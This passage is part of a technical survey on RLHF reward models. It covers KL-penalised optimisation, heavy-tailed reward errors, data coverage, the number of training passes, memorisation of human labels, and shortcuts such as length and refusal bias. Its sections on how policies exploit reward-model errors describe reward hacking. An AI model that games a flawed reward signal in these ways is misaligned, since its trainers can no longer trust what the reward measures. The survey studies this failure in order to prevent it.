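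Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for penalised policies. A small enough error guarantees that the optimised policy has less regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already optimal under the penalty. For a fixed error, data can still be unsafe, but only if bad responses are rarer than they would need to be without the penalty. A separate theorem covers RLHF with pairs drawn from the starting policy. Such data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. Language models probably meet this condition, since they give almost all possible responses a tiny probability.

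Rarer responses are more dangerous, even though the penalty makes them harder to reach, because the added loss shrinks much faster than the required score lead grows. A response with starting probability p needs a lead of about β log(1/p) to make up half of the optimised policy's output. The response appears in only about 2p of the pairs, so that lead adds roughly 2pβ log(1/p) to the expected loss. If β is 1 and p is 0.05%, the required lead is 7.6 and the added loss is 0.0076. If p is one in a billion, the lead is 20.7 and the added loss is 0.00000004.

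*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising a reward model under a KL penalty depends on how often the model makes extreme errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases, and light-tailed otherwise. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can put a very small probability on outputs with ever more extreme errors. Its proxy reward then grows without limit while its KL divergence from the starting policy approaches zero, and its true reward may be no higher than the starting policy's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high.

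Kwa and colleagues found some reassuring evidence in existing models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model scores that looked roughly normally distributed, which implies light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the base model's average, and was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence. But these tests measured scores, not errors, and the researchers think that real errors probably do depend on the true reward. The tests also did not vary how closely the reward model fitted its training labels.

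### Coverage and cautious estimates

Coverage is how well the data include the responses a policy will write. One measure is the largest ratio, across all responses, of the policy's probability of writing a response to that response's probability in the data. For a policy that always writes the bad response in the example, this ratio is 2,000.

Song and colleagues prove that when a reward model's scores are bounded, the shortfall of a KL-penalised policy is at most proportional to

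C × √(average squared reward error),

where C is the largest ratio for any policy within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. A ratio of 2,000 can make this guarantee useless even when the average error is small. They also point out that a limit on KL divergence does not keep C low by itself, because the ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence.

The researchers behind Iterative Data Smoothing had earlier shown how poor coverage can defeat a policy trained on the best-fitting reward. In Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, the true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Their counterexample has four responses, with weights of −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second:

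| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. The other is between responses 2 and 3, and response 2 wins it with probability about 0.27. If response 2 wins, the best-fitting weight on the first feature is positive. A policy that maximises the score then picks response 1 or 2 instead of response 4, which lowers its true reward by at least 1. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake, because both responses have the same value for the first feature. By the theorem, the expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The weights are bounded, so this failure does not require an infinite score gap.

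A pessimistic method avoids the failure. It finds each response's lowest score under any weights reasonably consistent with the data, then picks the response whose lowest score is highest. Responses 1 and 2 take a large deduction because only one comparison informs the first weight. Response 4 depends only on the second weight, which the other n − 1 comparisons measure well, so its deduction shrinks as 1/√n. With high probability, the shortfall shrinks at the same rate. Response 4 never appears in the data, but the data cover its features well, and the pessimistic method needs good coverage only for the best policy.

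For a neural network, nobody can easily compute the set of reward functions consistent with the data. Developers can instead train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for combining the scores:

cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−score/β)).

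Suppose two reward models give a bad response scores of 5 and −1, and both give an ordinary response a score of 0. The bad response has the higher average, 2, but its cautious score with β = 1 is −0.31, so the ordinary response wins when cautious scores are used. Averaging the scores and taking the lowest one are both limiting cases of the cautious-score formula. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves a related result, that pessimism improves best-of-N, but only in a deliberately simplified model.

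This kind of caution works only if the reward models disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even diverse ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, because their members share some failures. Training every member to near-zero loss on the same pairs would probably add to the shared errors, because they would all fit the same wrong labels.

### When the guarantees return

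The negative theorems describe the worst case. Fluri and colleagues define safety without considering how likely training is to produce the reward model that fails, and they acknowledge that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. Their results show that low error does not guarantee a good policy, but do not estimate how often policies fail.

Stronger assumptions can make pessimism unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal policy can then raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β). With β at 1, a bad response that the starting policy produces 0.05% of the time can become at most 2.7 times as common. Under these assumptions, the plain best-fitting reward is enough, provided that the data cover the best policy. The number of comparisons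 needed to come within ε of the best penalised reward grows only as 1/ε. The result does not apply to the four-response example, because the policy there maximises its score without any penalty.

However, this guarantee does not cover a reward model with near-zero training loss. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed 1, and the training loss cannot fall below log(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.313 nats. An average loss of 0.01 requires scores that span at least 4.6 points. With β at 1, this wider span raises the limit on how much more common a response can become from 2.7 times to about 99 times. With β at 0.1, the limit rises from about 22,000 times to about 10^20 times. Developers can clip or rescale the scores before optimising a policy, which Song and colleagues describe as standard practice. Rescaling restores the original limit, but any bad response that ranked highest still does.

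Collecting new comparisons addresses coverage more directly. Suppose the optimised policy writes the bad response 92% of the time, and labelers compare pairs of its responses. About 15% of the new pairs would compare the bad response with a different one, up from 0.1% of the original pairs. The online algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse draws one response from the current policy and the other from the starting policy, which would raise the share to about 92%. Most of the loss would then come from this mistake, and further training could correct it.

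Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that the advantage of fresh data can be large. Each round of labels moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next round of responses covers the best policy better. Apart from a shared coverage term, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows as log(1/ε) with fresh data, and as 1/ε² in the worst case for any method limited to pairs from the starting policy. At an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The proof assumes policies of a simple form and applies to a method that trains the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. For RLHF with a reward model retrained as comparisons accumulate, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a total regret that grows roughly as √T over T rounds, so the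 average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Labels can also help before optimisation begins, if developers choose the right responses to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that answered trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer. Optimising the model against an AI judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge's scores on 256 answers sampled from the original model still left the error rate after optimisation above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were right. When the 256 answers came from a distribution designed to cover the policies that optimisation might produce, the error rate fell to 2.1%. The test isolates the effect of coverage, though it allowed only two answers per question and used a prompted judge instead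 of a trained reward model.

Fitting the original pairs more closely has no comparable effect. If a kind of response appears in one pair in a million, a data set of 150,000 pairs has an 86% chance of containing no example of it. The training loss then does not depend on the score for that kind of response, so it can reach zero even if the score is wrong. Stopping training earlier would not add the missing comparisons, but it would keep the scores smaller, which would make a KL penalty more effective. In the example above, with β at 1, doubling every score would raise the share of bad responses from 6.9% to 92%, as halving β does.

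## Training runs on human labels: one pass or several

Developers have mostly trained reward models for a single pass over the preference labels to avoid fitting them closely. The papers that established this practice offer little evidence for it, and later training runs suggest that a second pass often does no harm. However, the number of passes does not show how far the training loss fell, so these runs are only indirect evidence about near-zero loss.

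### Where the one-pass rule comes from

The single-pass rule is older than InstructGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built reward models from GPT-2 with as few as 5,000 human choices, and used a single pass to avoid overfitting such a small data set. When they collected more labels during policy training, they restarted the reward model from the original language model instead of training it further, so no version trained on the same label twice.

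For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, which took roughly 500 updates. They noted in an appendix that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but that several passes quickly overfitted the model and obviously worsened validation loss. They did not show a curve for this overfitting or mention accuracy. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless cite it as the observation they aim to explain with their theory of reward overfitting.

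At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, also for one pass "to mitigate overfitting". They did publish learning curves, but the curves end with the first pass, so they show the value of new comparisons and not the effect of repeating old ones. On the helpfulness data, the researchers fitted the formula

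accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. A second pass adds no new comparisons, so it would probably add less than that, and stopping after one pass probably cost little accuracy.

For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta had far more data, combining 1.4 million comparisons they collected with public data sets. They trained for one pass because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments, which they do not describe further. Their accuracy figures suggest that a closely fitted model would have to memorise many unpredictable labels. The helpfulness reward model matched 80.7% of the labels on held-out pairs where labelers had called the preferred response "significantly better", but only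 54.7%, close to chance, where they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure.

### Repeated responses within a single pass

Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model overfits within one pass when the pairs are shuffled. This finding is more specific because it suggests a cause. Each of the K responses in a ranking appears in K − 1 pairs, so with nine responses, each appears in eight of the 36 pairs.

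If the training program shuffles all pairs into one list, pairs from the same ranking usually end up in different batches, and the network updates between them. By the time it reaches the eighth pair containing a given response, it has already trained on that response seven times. The other response differs each time, but the labels are related. A response that has won its first four pairs probably ranked near the top, so the network can fit the remaining pairs by memorizing a high score for that text, without learning anything about why the labeler liked it.

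Shuffling the pairs also repeats labeling mistakes. A labeler who accidentally ranks the best of nine responses last reverses eight of the 36 pairwise labels, and training then pushes the network towards the same mistake in up to eight separate updates.

Ouyang and colleagues remove these repeats by keeping all pairs from one prompt together. The network scores each of the nine responses once, the program computes all 36 margins from those scores, and the average loss over the 36 pairs contributes to one update. Every margin comes from the network before it has trained on any of these pairs. The method also takes less computation, since processing the pairs separately would mean reading 72 responses instead of nine. Lambert explains that averaging also prevents prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one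 with four.

Grouping the pairs prevents the network from being trained on a mistaken ranking again later in the pass, but it does not correct the ranking, and all eight reversed labels still affect the one update. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how much the validation results improved. Grouping also changed how much weight each prompt received, so less repetition may not account for the whole improvement.

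Ziegler and colleagues had avoided the problem differently. Their labelers chose the best of four responses, and the loss compared the chosen response with all four at once, so the model trained on each response once per pass.

### How held-out loss can rise while accuracy holds

Later papers trained reward models for longer, with less alarming results. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) includes curves for reward models trained with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a fixed network. Validation loss levelled off during the second pass and did not improve in the third. The researchers therefore used two passes with adapters but only one when training all the weights, which they considered more prone to overfitting. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant fall in held-out accuracy for some reward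 models trained for five passes.

That last result seems to contradict Ouyang and colleagues' report of obvious deterioration. But Ouyang and colleagues were describing loss, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a reward model has these margins on ten held-out pairs:

| | After one pass | After several passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly ordered pairs | 7, each with a margin of 1 | 8, each with a margin of 2 |
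| Wrongly ordered pairs | 3, each with a margin of −1 | 1 with a margin of −1, 1 with a margin of −8 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Average loss | 0.613 | 1.033 |

Accuracy improves by ten percentage points, but the loss rises by more than two thirds. The pair with a margin of −8 has a loss of 8.0, more than three quarters of the total for all ten pairs. That pair counts as only one mistake when accuracy is calculated, however large the margin.

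Uniform inflation of the scores only partly explains the higher loss in this example. Dividing every score by about 6.4 reduces the later model's loss to 0.667, the lowest that rescaling can achieve. The earlier model can reach 0.611 with its own best rescaling, despite its lower accuracy. The confident error can also change which response best-of-N picks, which uniform inflation cannot do. A developer who sees validation loss rise should check both accuracy and the most confident errors.

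Bai and colleagues tested whether their reward models' score margins were well calibrated after one pass. When a well-calibrated model scores one response 2 points above another, it should agree with the human label about 88% of the time. Their models trained only on helpfulness data were very close to calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. They considered calibration important because reinforcement learning uses the scores directly. A training loss near zero requires much larger margins on almost every training pair. A model that was well calibrated after one pass will therefore become overconfident on new pairs, unless it gives them much smaller margins than the training pairs.

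### One, two and three passes compared

For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models of their own while varying the number of passes, the learning rate, the base model and the data. Most of the labels did not come directly from people. The larger data set, called Tulu, has 270,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the smaller one, Skywork, has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference data. These are the average benchmark scores from the first experiments, where guessing would score about 25 on most of the test:

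| Base model and data | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 8B, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 7B, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second pass raised the score in four of the five settings, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. A third pass never improved on the second. At the highest learning rate, each additional pass lowered the score by about three points. The smallest gains may be due to chance, since two other reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1.

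After these experiments, Malik and colleagues dropped the three-pass setting. They then listed the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of those models had trained for two passes. If the number of passes made no difference and the team had tried one and two passes equally often, we would expect about nine. This suggests that a second pass is rarely harmful, but not that it is generally better.

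The team also used some of the reward models for best-of-16 and for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested the resulting answers on tasks such as mathematics and following instructions. Four comparisons differ only in the number of passes. The table shows how the scores changed with the additional training:

| Base model, data and learning rate | Passes | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
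|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B after reinforcement learning, both data sets, 0.000001 | 1 to 2 | +3.9 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Tulu 8B, Skywork data, 0.000003 | 1 to 2 | +1.1 | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data, 0.000001 | 2 to 3 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data, 0.00002 | 1 to 3 | −5.8 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that training for several passes does not inherently hurt downstream performance. The best-of-16 results fit that conclusion for two passes but less well for three. PPO scores are lower with more passes in all four comparisons, but the differences are small, given that the two reward models with identical settings led to scores 0.8 points apart. The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show whether a policy improved at first and then declined as it exploited the reward model.

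Neither table shows how closely the reward models fitted their labels. A reward model with a training loss of 0.2 after two passes could still rank up to 29% of its training pairs against their labels, compared with at most 1.4% at a loss of 0.01. The number of passes is a poor substitute for training loss because the learning rate also matters. The highest rate in these experiments was twenty times the lowest, so one pass at the highest rate may change the network more than three at the lowest. In the first table, one pass at the highest rate gave a lower score than three at the lowest. To isolate the effect of close fitting, researchers would need to save copies of one reward model as its training loss falls towards zero and test each copy on new pairs. If GPT-4o judges more consistently than people do, its labels also contain fewer mistakes for a reward model to memorise on a second pass.

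Developers of open reward models differ in how many passes they train for. Malik and colleagues cite four projects from 2024, including Skywork-Reward and HelpSteer2, that trained for two or more passes with strong results, but note that developers of recent releases do not discuss the experiments behind this choice. Of their own 2025 models with listed settings, the one with the highest benchmark score (72.9) was trained for one pass. A limited search found no pass counts for other leading open reward models from 2025 and 2026.

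### When fitting the training data closely helps

Before collecting comparisons, InstructGPT's developers fine-tuned language models for 16 passes, not one, to imitate answers written by labelers. Validation loss began to worsen after the first pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores for the models' answers and people's ratings of them. The team therefore chose its final models by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

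In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect. They fine-tuned language models on worked solutions that often run to thousands of tokens, then tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. With the number of updates fixed at 51,200, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 solutions, but 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. As the number of passes grew, training loss approached zero and validation loss rose substantially, while test scores improved.

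More passes over the same data helped too. With 1,600 mathematics solutions written by a larger model, the average score rose from 22.1% after four passes to 35.5% after 16. In the main experiment, the gains stopped once the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. Olmo 3's scores then stayed level, but the smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from a peak of 29.1% at eight passes to 12.4% at 128.

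Kopiczko and colleagues do not establish why repetition helps. They suggest that it may bring out abilities the model already had, and the same could be true of a reward model, which also starts from a trained language model. But part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which a reward model does not need to learn because it always produces a score. Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers within the limit after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and unfinished answers scored zero.

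The validation losses also measure different things. A language model can solve a problem correctly in very different words from the held-out solution, so a higher loss on that solution may not matter. A reward model's actual task is to predict held-out preferences. A rise in its validation loss may reflect only overconfidence, but its held-out accuracy should improve if further passes are making it better at that task. In Malik and colleagues' first experiments, the benchmark scores stopped improving after two passes.

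A worked solution gives the network thousands of tokens to predict, and fitting them requires it to reproduce the intermediate steps. A preference label records only one choice between two texts, which a network can memorise from any detail that distinguishes them. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo 3 learned about as well from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems and still contained useful reasoning. A wrong preference label contains no such reasoning and trains the reward model to score the worse response higher, an effect that each further pass strengthens.

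## What reward models memorise from human labels

Memorising labels can make a reward model worse at judging new responses, depending on which labels it memorises and which details of the responses it uses to do so. To identify both, Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models dozens of times on two sets of human labels.

### Measuring memorisation pair by pair

Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, comes from Feldman's work on rare cases. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used it to study how a language model's predictions change when its training data omit a particular document. For a preference pair, it is

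average probability of the labelled choice when the pair is in training − average probability when it is held out,

where each average is taken over several models trained on different subsets of the data.

Suppose that in one pair the preferred response answers the question and the other ignores it. Models trained on this pair give its label a probability of 95%, and models trained without it give 90%, so counterfactual memorisation, the difference between the two, is 0.05. In a second pair, the labeler preferred a one-word reply to a full paragraph. The probabilities for this label are 85% and 20%, so counterfactual memorisation is 0.65. The models could learn the first label from other pairs, but they mostly had to memorise the second.

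A low value can also come from a pair that the models get wrong either way, with probabilities of, say, 25% and 20%. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore plot the two probabilities against each other, as Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) did for machine translation in *Memorisation Cartography*. Neither the plot nor the measure can identify mistaken labels. The numbers could be the same whether the one-word reply won because of a careless click or because the labeler wanted a short answer.

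### Twenty-five reward models for each data set

The first data set, PRISM, contains conversations that 1,396 people in 38 countries had with language models. They rated each response from 1 to 100. In the first turn of a conversation, they saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 models, and in later turns they saw two responses from the model they had rated highest in the first. This gives 57,900 preference pairs. The second data set is the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses written by the same Llama model.

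The reward models started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training changed only low-rank adapters with 22.5 million parameters, about 2% of the total. For each data set, the researchers made 25 splits, each leaving out a fifth of the users. Every pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five.

Splitting by user stops a model from learning a person's tastes from that person's other pairs. But it also adds or removes all of a person's pairs together, an average of about 41 in PRISM and 178 in Community Alignment. Some of these pairs share a response, so a model can fit one pair partly by training on another. The measure therefore includes more than the effect of a single label.

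Held-out accuracy was highest after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. The researchers trained for three passes to study memorisation, and accuracy fell to about 63% and 69%. They report that longer runs had substantially worse validation scores, but don't say how much worse. In five runs continued for ten passes, training loss kept dropping sharply at the end of each pass, which they take as a sign that the models had memorised all the data.

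Fitting these labels more closely made the models slightly worse at predicting new people's choices. A second pass had usually helped in Malik and colleagues' experiments, where most of the labels came from GPT-4o.

Most pairs had high probabilities whether or not they were in training, and few had high counterfactual memorisation. To see what set those few apart, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as length, emotion and whether it complied with the request. They added what the data sets recorded about users and models, then trained a small network to predict each pair's results from these features. The table shows how much the main groups of features contributed to the predictions, on average (larger numbers mean more influence):

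| Data set and features | Probability when trained on | Probability when held out | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM: human margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PRISM: compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community Alignment: human margin | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
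| Community Alignment: user's background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community Alignment: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

These are associations, and the researchers note that establishing causes would require experiments on the reward models' internal representations. The features explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, because each held-out average comes from only five models.

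A smaller repeat on PRISM, with a 3-billion-parameter model and ten splits, gave results that correlated strongly with the original ones. The larger model memorised slightly more and predicted held-out pairs only slightly better. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. Earlier studies found that models trained with adapters memorise less than fully trained ones, so a fully trained reward model might memorise more than these did.

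### Pairs with a clear human preference

In PRISM, the human margin is the difference between a person's ratings of the two responses. On pairs it had trained on, a reward model assigned the label a higher probability when the margin was larger. On held-out pairs, the margin made little difference except at the extremes.

Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would score obvious pairs by general rules and memorise only the subtle or controversial ones. The preference loss may encourage the opposite, which they call misallocated memorisation, because widening the score gap on a clear-cut pair is a safe way to reduce the loss.

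However, the experiment's design may have caused part of this pattern. For PRISM, the researchers added the human margin to the loss, following a method from Llama 2 that requires a wider score gap when the human preference is stronger. They did not do this for Community Alignment, where the human margin was still the strongest predictor, but they had to estimate that margin from prompts that several people had answered. If three of four people choose response A over response B, the best-fitting scores give A a probability of 75%, so the fourth person's label gets only 25%, whereas unanimous labels can all approach 100%. Contested pairs would therefore be harder to fit regardless of how the model's memorisation was distributed across pairs.

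The human margin had surprisingly little effect on held-out pairs in PRISM, given how much it mattered for Llama 2's reward model. This may be because people use a 100-point scale differently, so a 30-point gap means a strong preference for one person and a mild one for another.

The pattern may not last as the loss approaches zero, because a reward model can reach such a low loss only by also fitting nearly all the subtle, controversial and mislabelled preference pairs.

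### Who wrote the response and who judged it

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 language models much as people's ratings did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 to 0.85. When people preferred the response from the less popular model, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on training pairs. Apparently, they had learned to score the more popular model's response higher and had memorised many of the exceptions.

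Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as a data set artefact, because a particular model's style is not why people prefer its response. But better models write better responses, so which model wrote a response may be a proxy for aspects of quality that the 84 features did not capture.

Two studies of other reward models suggest that style matters to some extent. *CHARM* (2025) compared scores from five popular reward models with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses from competing models. The scores generally rose with the ratings, but some models received higher scores than their ratings justified. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others. This measure of style correlated weakly with the score in all five reward models tested, at about 0.1 on average and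 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked responses. The correlations also do not fully separate style from quality, since a response typical of a strong model is likely to be good.

In Community Alignment, where one model wrote every response, the user's background was a stronger predictor. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with no more than secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no substantial difference in these people's English or topics, but about nine in ten of them had joined in a second recruitment round, which aimed to include more people with less education. They conclude that the reward models memorised something specific to this group from its prompts and choices.

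Noisier labels in the second round would produce the same pattern, because a model can fit unpredictable labels only by memorising them. A real difference in preferences would also produce it. The remedy depends on the cause, because stopping training early can keep a model from fitting noise but cannot teach it what an underrepresented group prefers.

### Length, compliance and their exceptions

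Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much on held-out PRISM pairs as on training pairs. The reward models tended to score longer and more complex responses higher. This matched the human labels when people had preferred the longer response, but the models had to memorise many of the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter one.

A second analysis, which looked for recurring differences between responses without using a list of features, gave similar results. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had brief preferred responses, some only one word long. Pairs the models got right either way tended to have long, neutral preferred responses that did what the user asked. Pairs on politically charged topics, where users disagree, fell in between. The analysis found few clear differences in Community Alignment.

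Compliance had a similar effect to length. The models did well on unseen pairs when the preferred response complied with the request, but they largely had to memorise the pairs in which people preferred a refusal. Sycophancy had little effect overall. The models did worse on unseen pairs when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question, so they do not seem to have rewarded that kind of agreement by default.

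A low training loss can hide a reward model's reliance on shortcuts such as length. Suppose the longer response wins 60 of 100 training pairs and the model finds no other useful pattern. Scoring by length alone gives it 60% accuracy. If it then memorises the 40 exceptions, its training accuracy rises to 100% and its training loss can approach zero. On new pairs, it still scores by length and is right about 60% of the time.

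### Shortcuts that come from the labels

Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation only after three passes, so their study cannot show whether these shortcuts grow stronger as a model fits its labels more closely. Other studies suggest that reward models can learn shortcuts from the labels without overfitting.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference data sets for features that predict which response people choose, leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers. Predictions based on an average of four features per pair, each described briefly in plain language, achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a topic, whereas Community Alignment's differed more in content and values. This may explain why the second analysis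 found clearer patterns in PRISM.

In data from Chatbot Arena, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other questions hardly changed. Because only the labels differed, this is good evidence that the model had learned to penalise refusals from the original labels.

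*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tested reward models on pairs of responses rewritten to differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons on average, and in more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

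The researchers traced some of this to the training data. When only one response used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. They suggest that reward models amplify such small imbalances, but their tests count only which response scores higher, not by how much. A 54.4% preference justifies a score advantage of only 0.18, yet if two responses are otherwise equal, that is enough for the jargon version to win every time. A reward model could therefore show a strong bias on these tests without overfitting, though it would still be wrong about what people want when jargon is the only difference.

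A shortcut can also reverse when the training data changes. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that bias, penalised wordiness and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. All five also penalised expressions of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a hedge.

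Training on human labels can also reduce a stylistic bias. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a reward model, one of which had also been trained on Anthropic's comparisons. With the extra training, the estimated score advantage of harmless text rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The model still disagreed with 26% of the human labels in Anthropic's data, so its loss was far from zero. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both versions ranked against the label, compared with 86% of the pairs that both ranked in line with it. GPT-4's judgement is fallible, but the gap suggests that many of the labels the model had not fitted were mistaken or ambiguous, so the model would have to memorise them to fit the data more closely.

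### How shortcuts could lead to reward hacking

During optimisation, a policy writes new responses, and the memorised exceptions seldom apply to them. If the reward model otherwise gives higher scores to long, compliant responses in a favoured model's style, the policy can raise its reward by writing more of them. Verhoeven and colleagues did not optimise a policy to test this.

Memorisation is a risk more because it affects how the reward model scores new text than because the policy might pick up the memorised examples. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), which studied a different question, found a low risk that a policy would memorise its reward model's training data.

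A shortcut such as rewarding length may do little damage under mild optimisation. Suppose a reward model scores a response as its quality plus half its length, where the two are independent, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. Best-of-64 then picks a response about 2.1 above average in quality, compared with 2.3 if length did not count. The response is also about 1.0 above average in length.

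Fein and colleagues found that length bias did similarly little harm in practice. They removed the component of each reward model's internal state most closely associated with length, then used the model to choose among 64 answers to each school mathematics problem. Average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The bias could do more harm in reinforcement learning, which can keep making responses longer.

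Correcting one shortcut may also leave others for the policy to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how removing the reward for one feature, such as length or sycophancy, can redirect optimisation towards others, because these features are correlated with one another and with quality. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six possible routes to reward hacking from just 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, including redundant elaboration, polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

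Even a benchmark can contain such shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting help predict the labels in parts of RewardBench 2, and that an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly in the benchmark's safety section. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or response-writing models for testing.

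## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Nobody knows for certain which labels in a human-labelled data set are wrong. Researchers therefore corrupt some labels at a known rate, train a reward model on the result, and test it on labels they left unchanged. Accuracy on the unchanged labels falls as the corruption rate increases, though usually by less than the share of wrong labels. However, researchers stopped training most of these models well before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

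### Slips, hard pairs and disagreement

A labeler who clicks the wrong button produces a random flip, which is equally likely on every pair. Errors of judgement are more common on pairs of similar quality. Im and Li model both. For random flips, each label reverses with a fixed probability. For errors of judgement, a labeler picks the better response with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/ω)),

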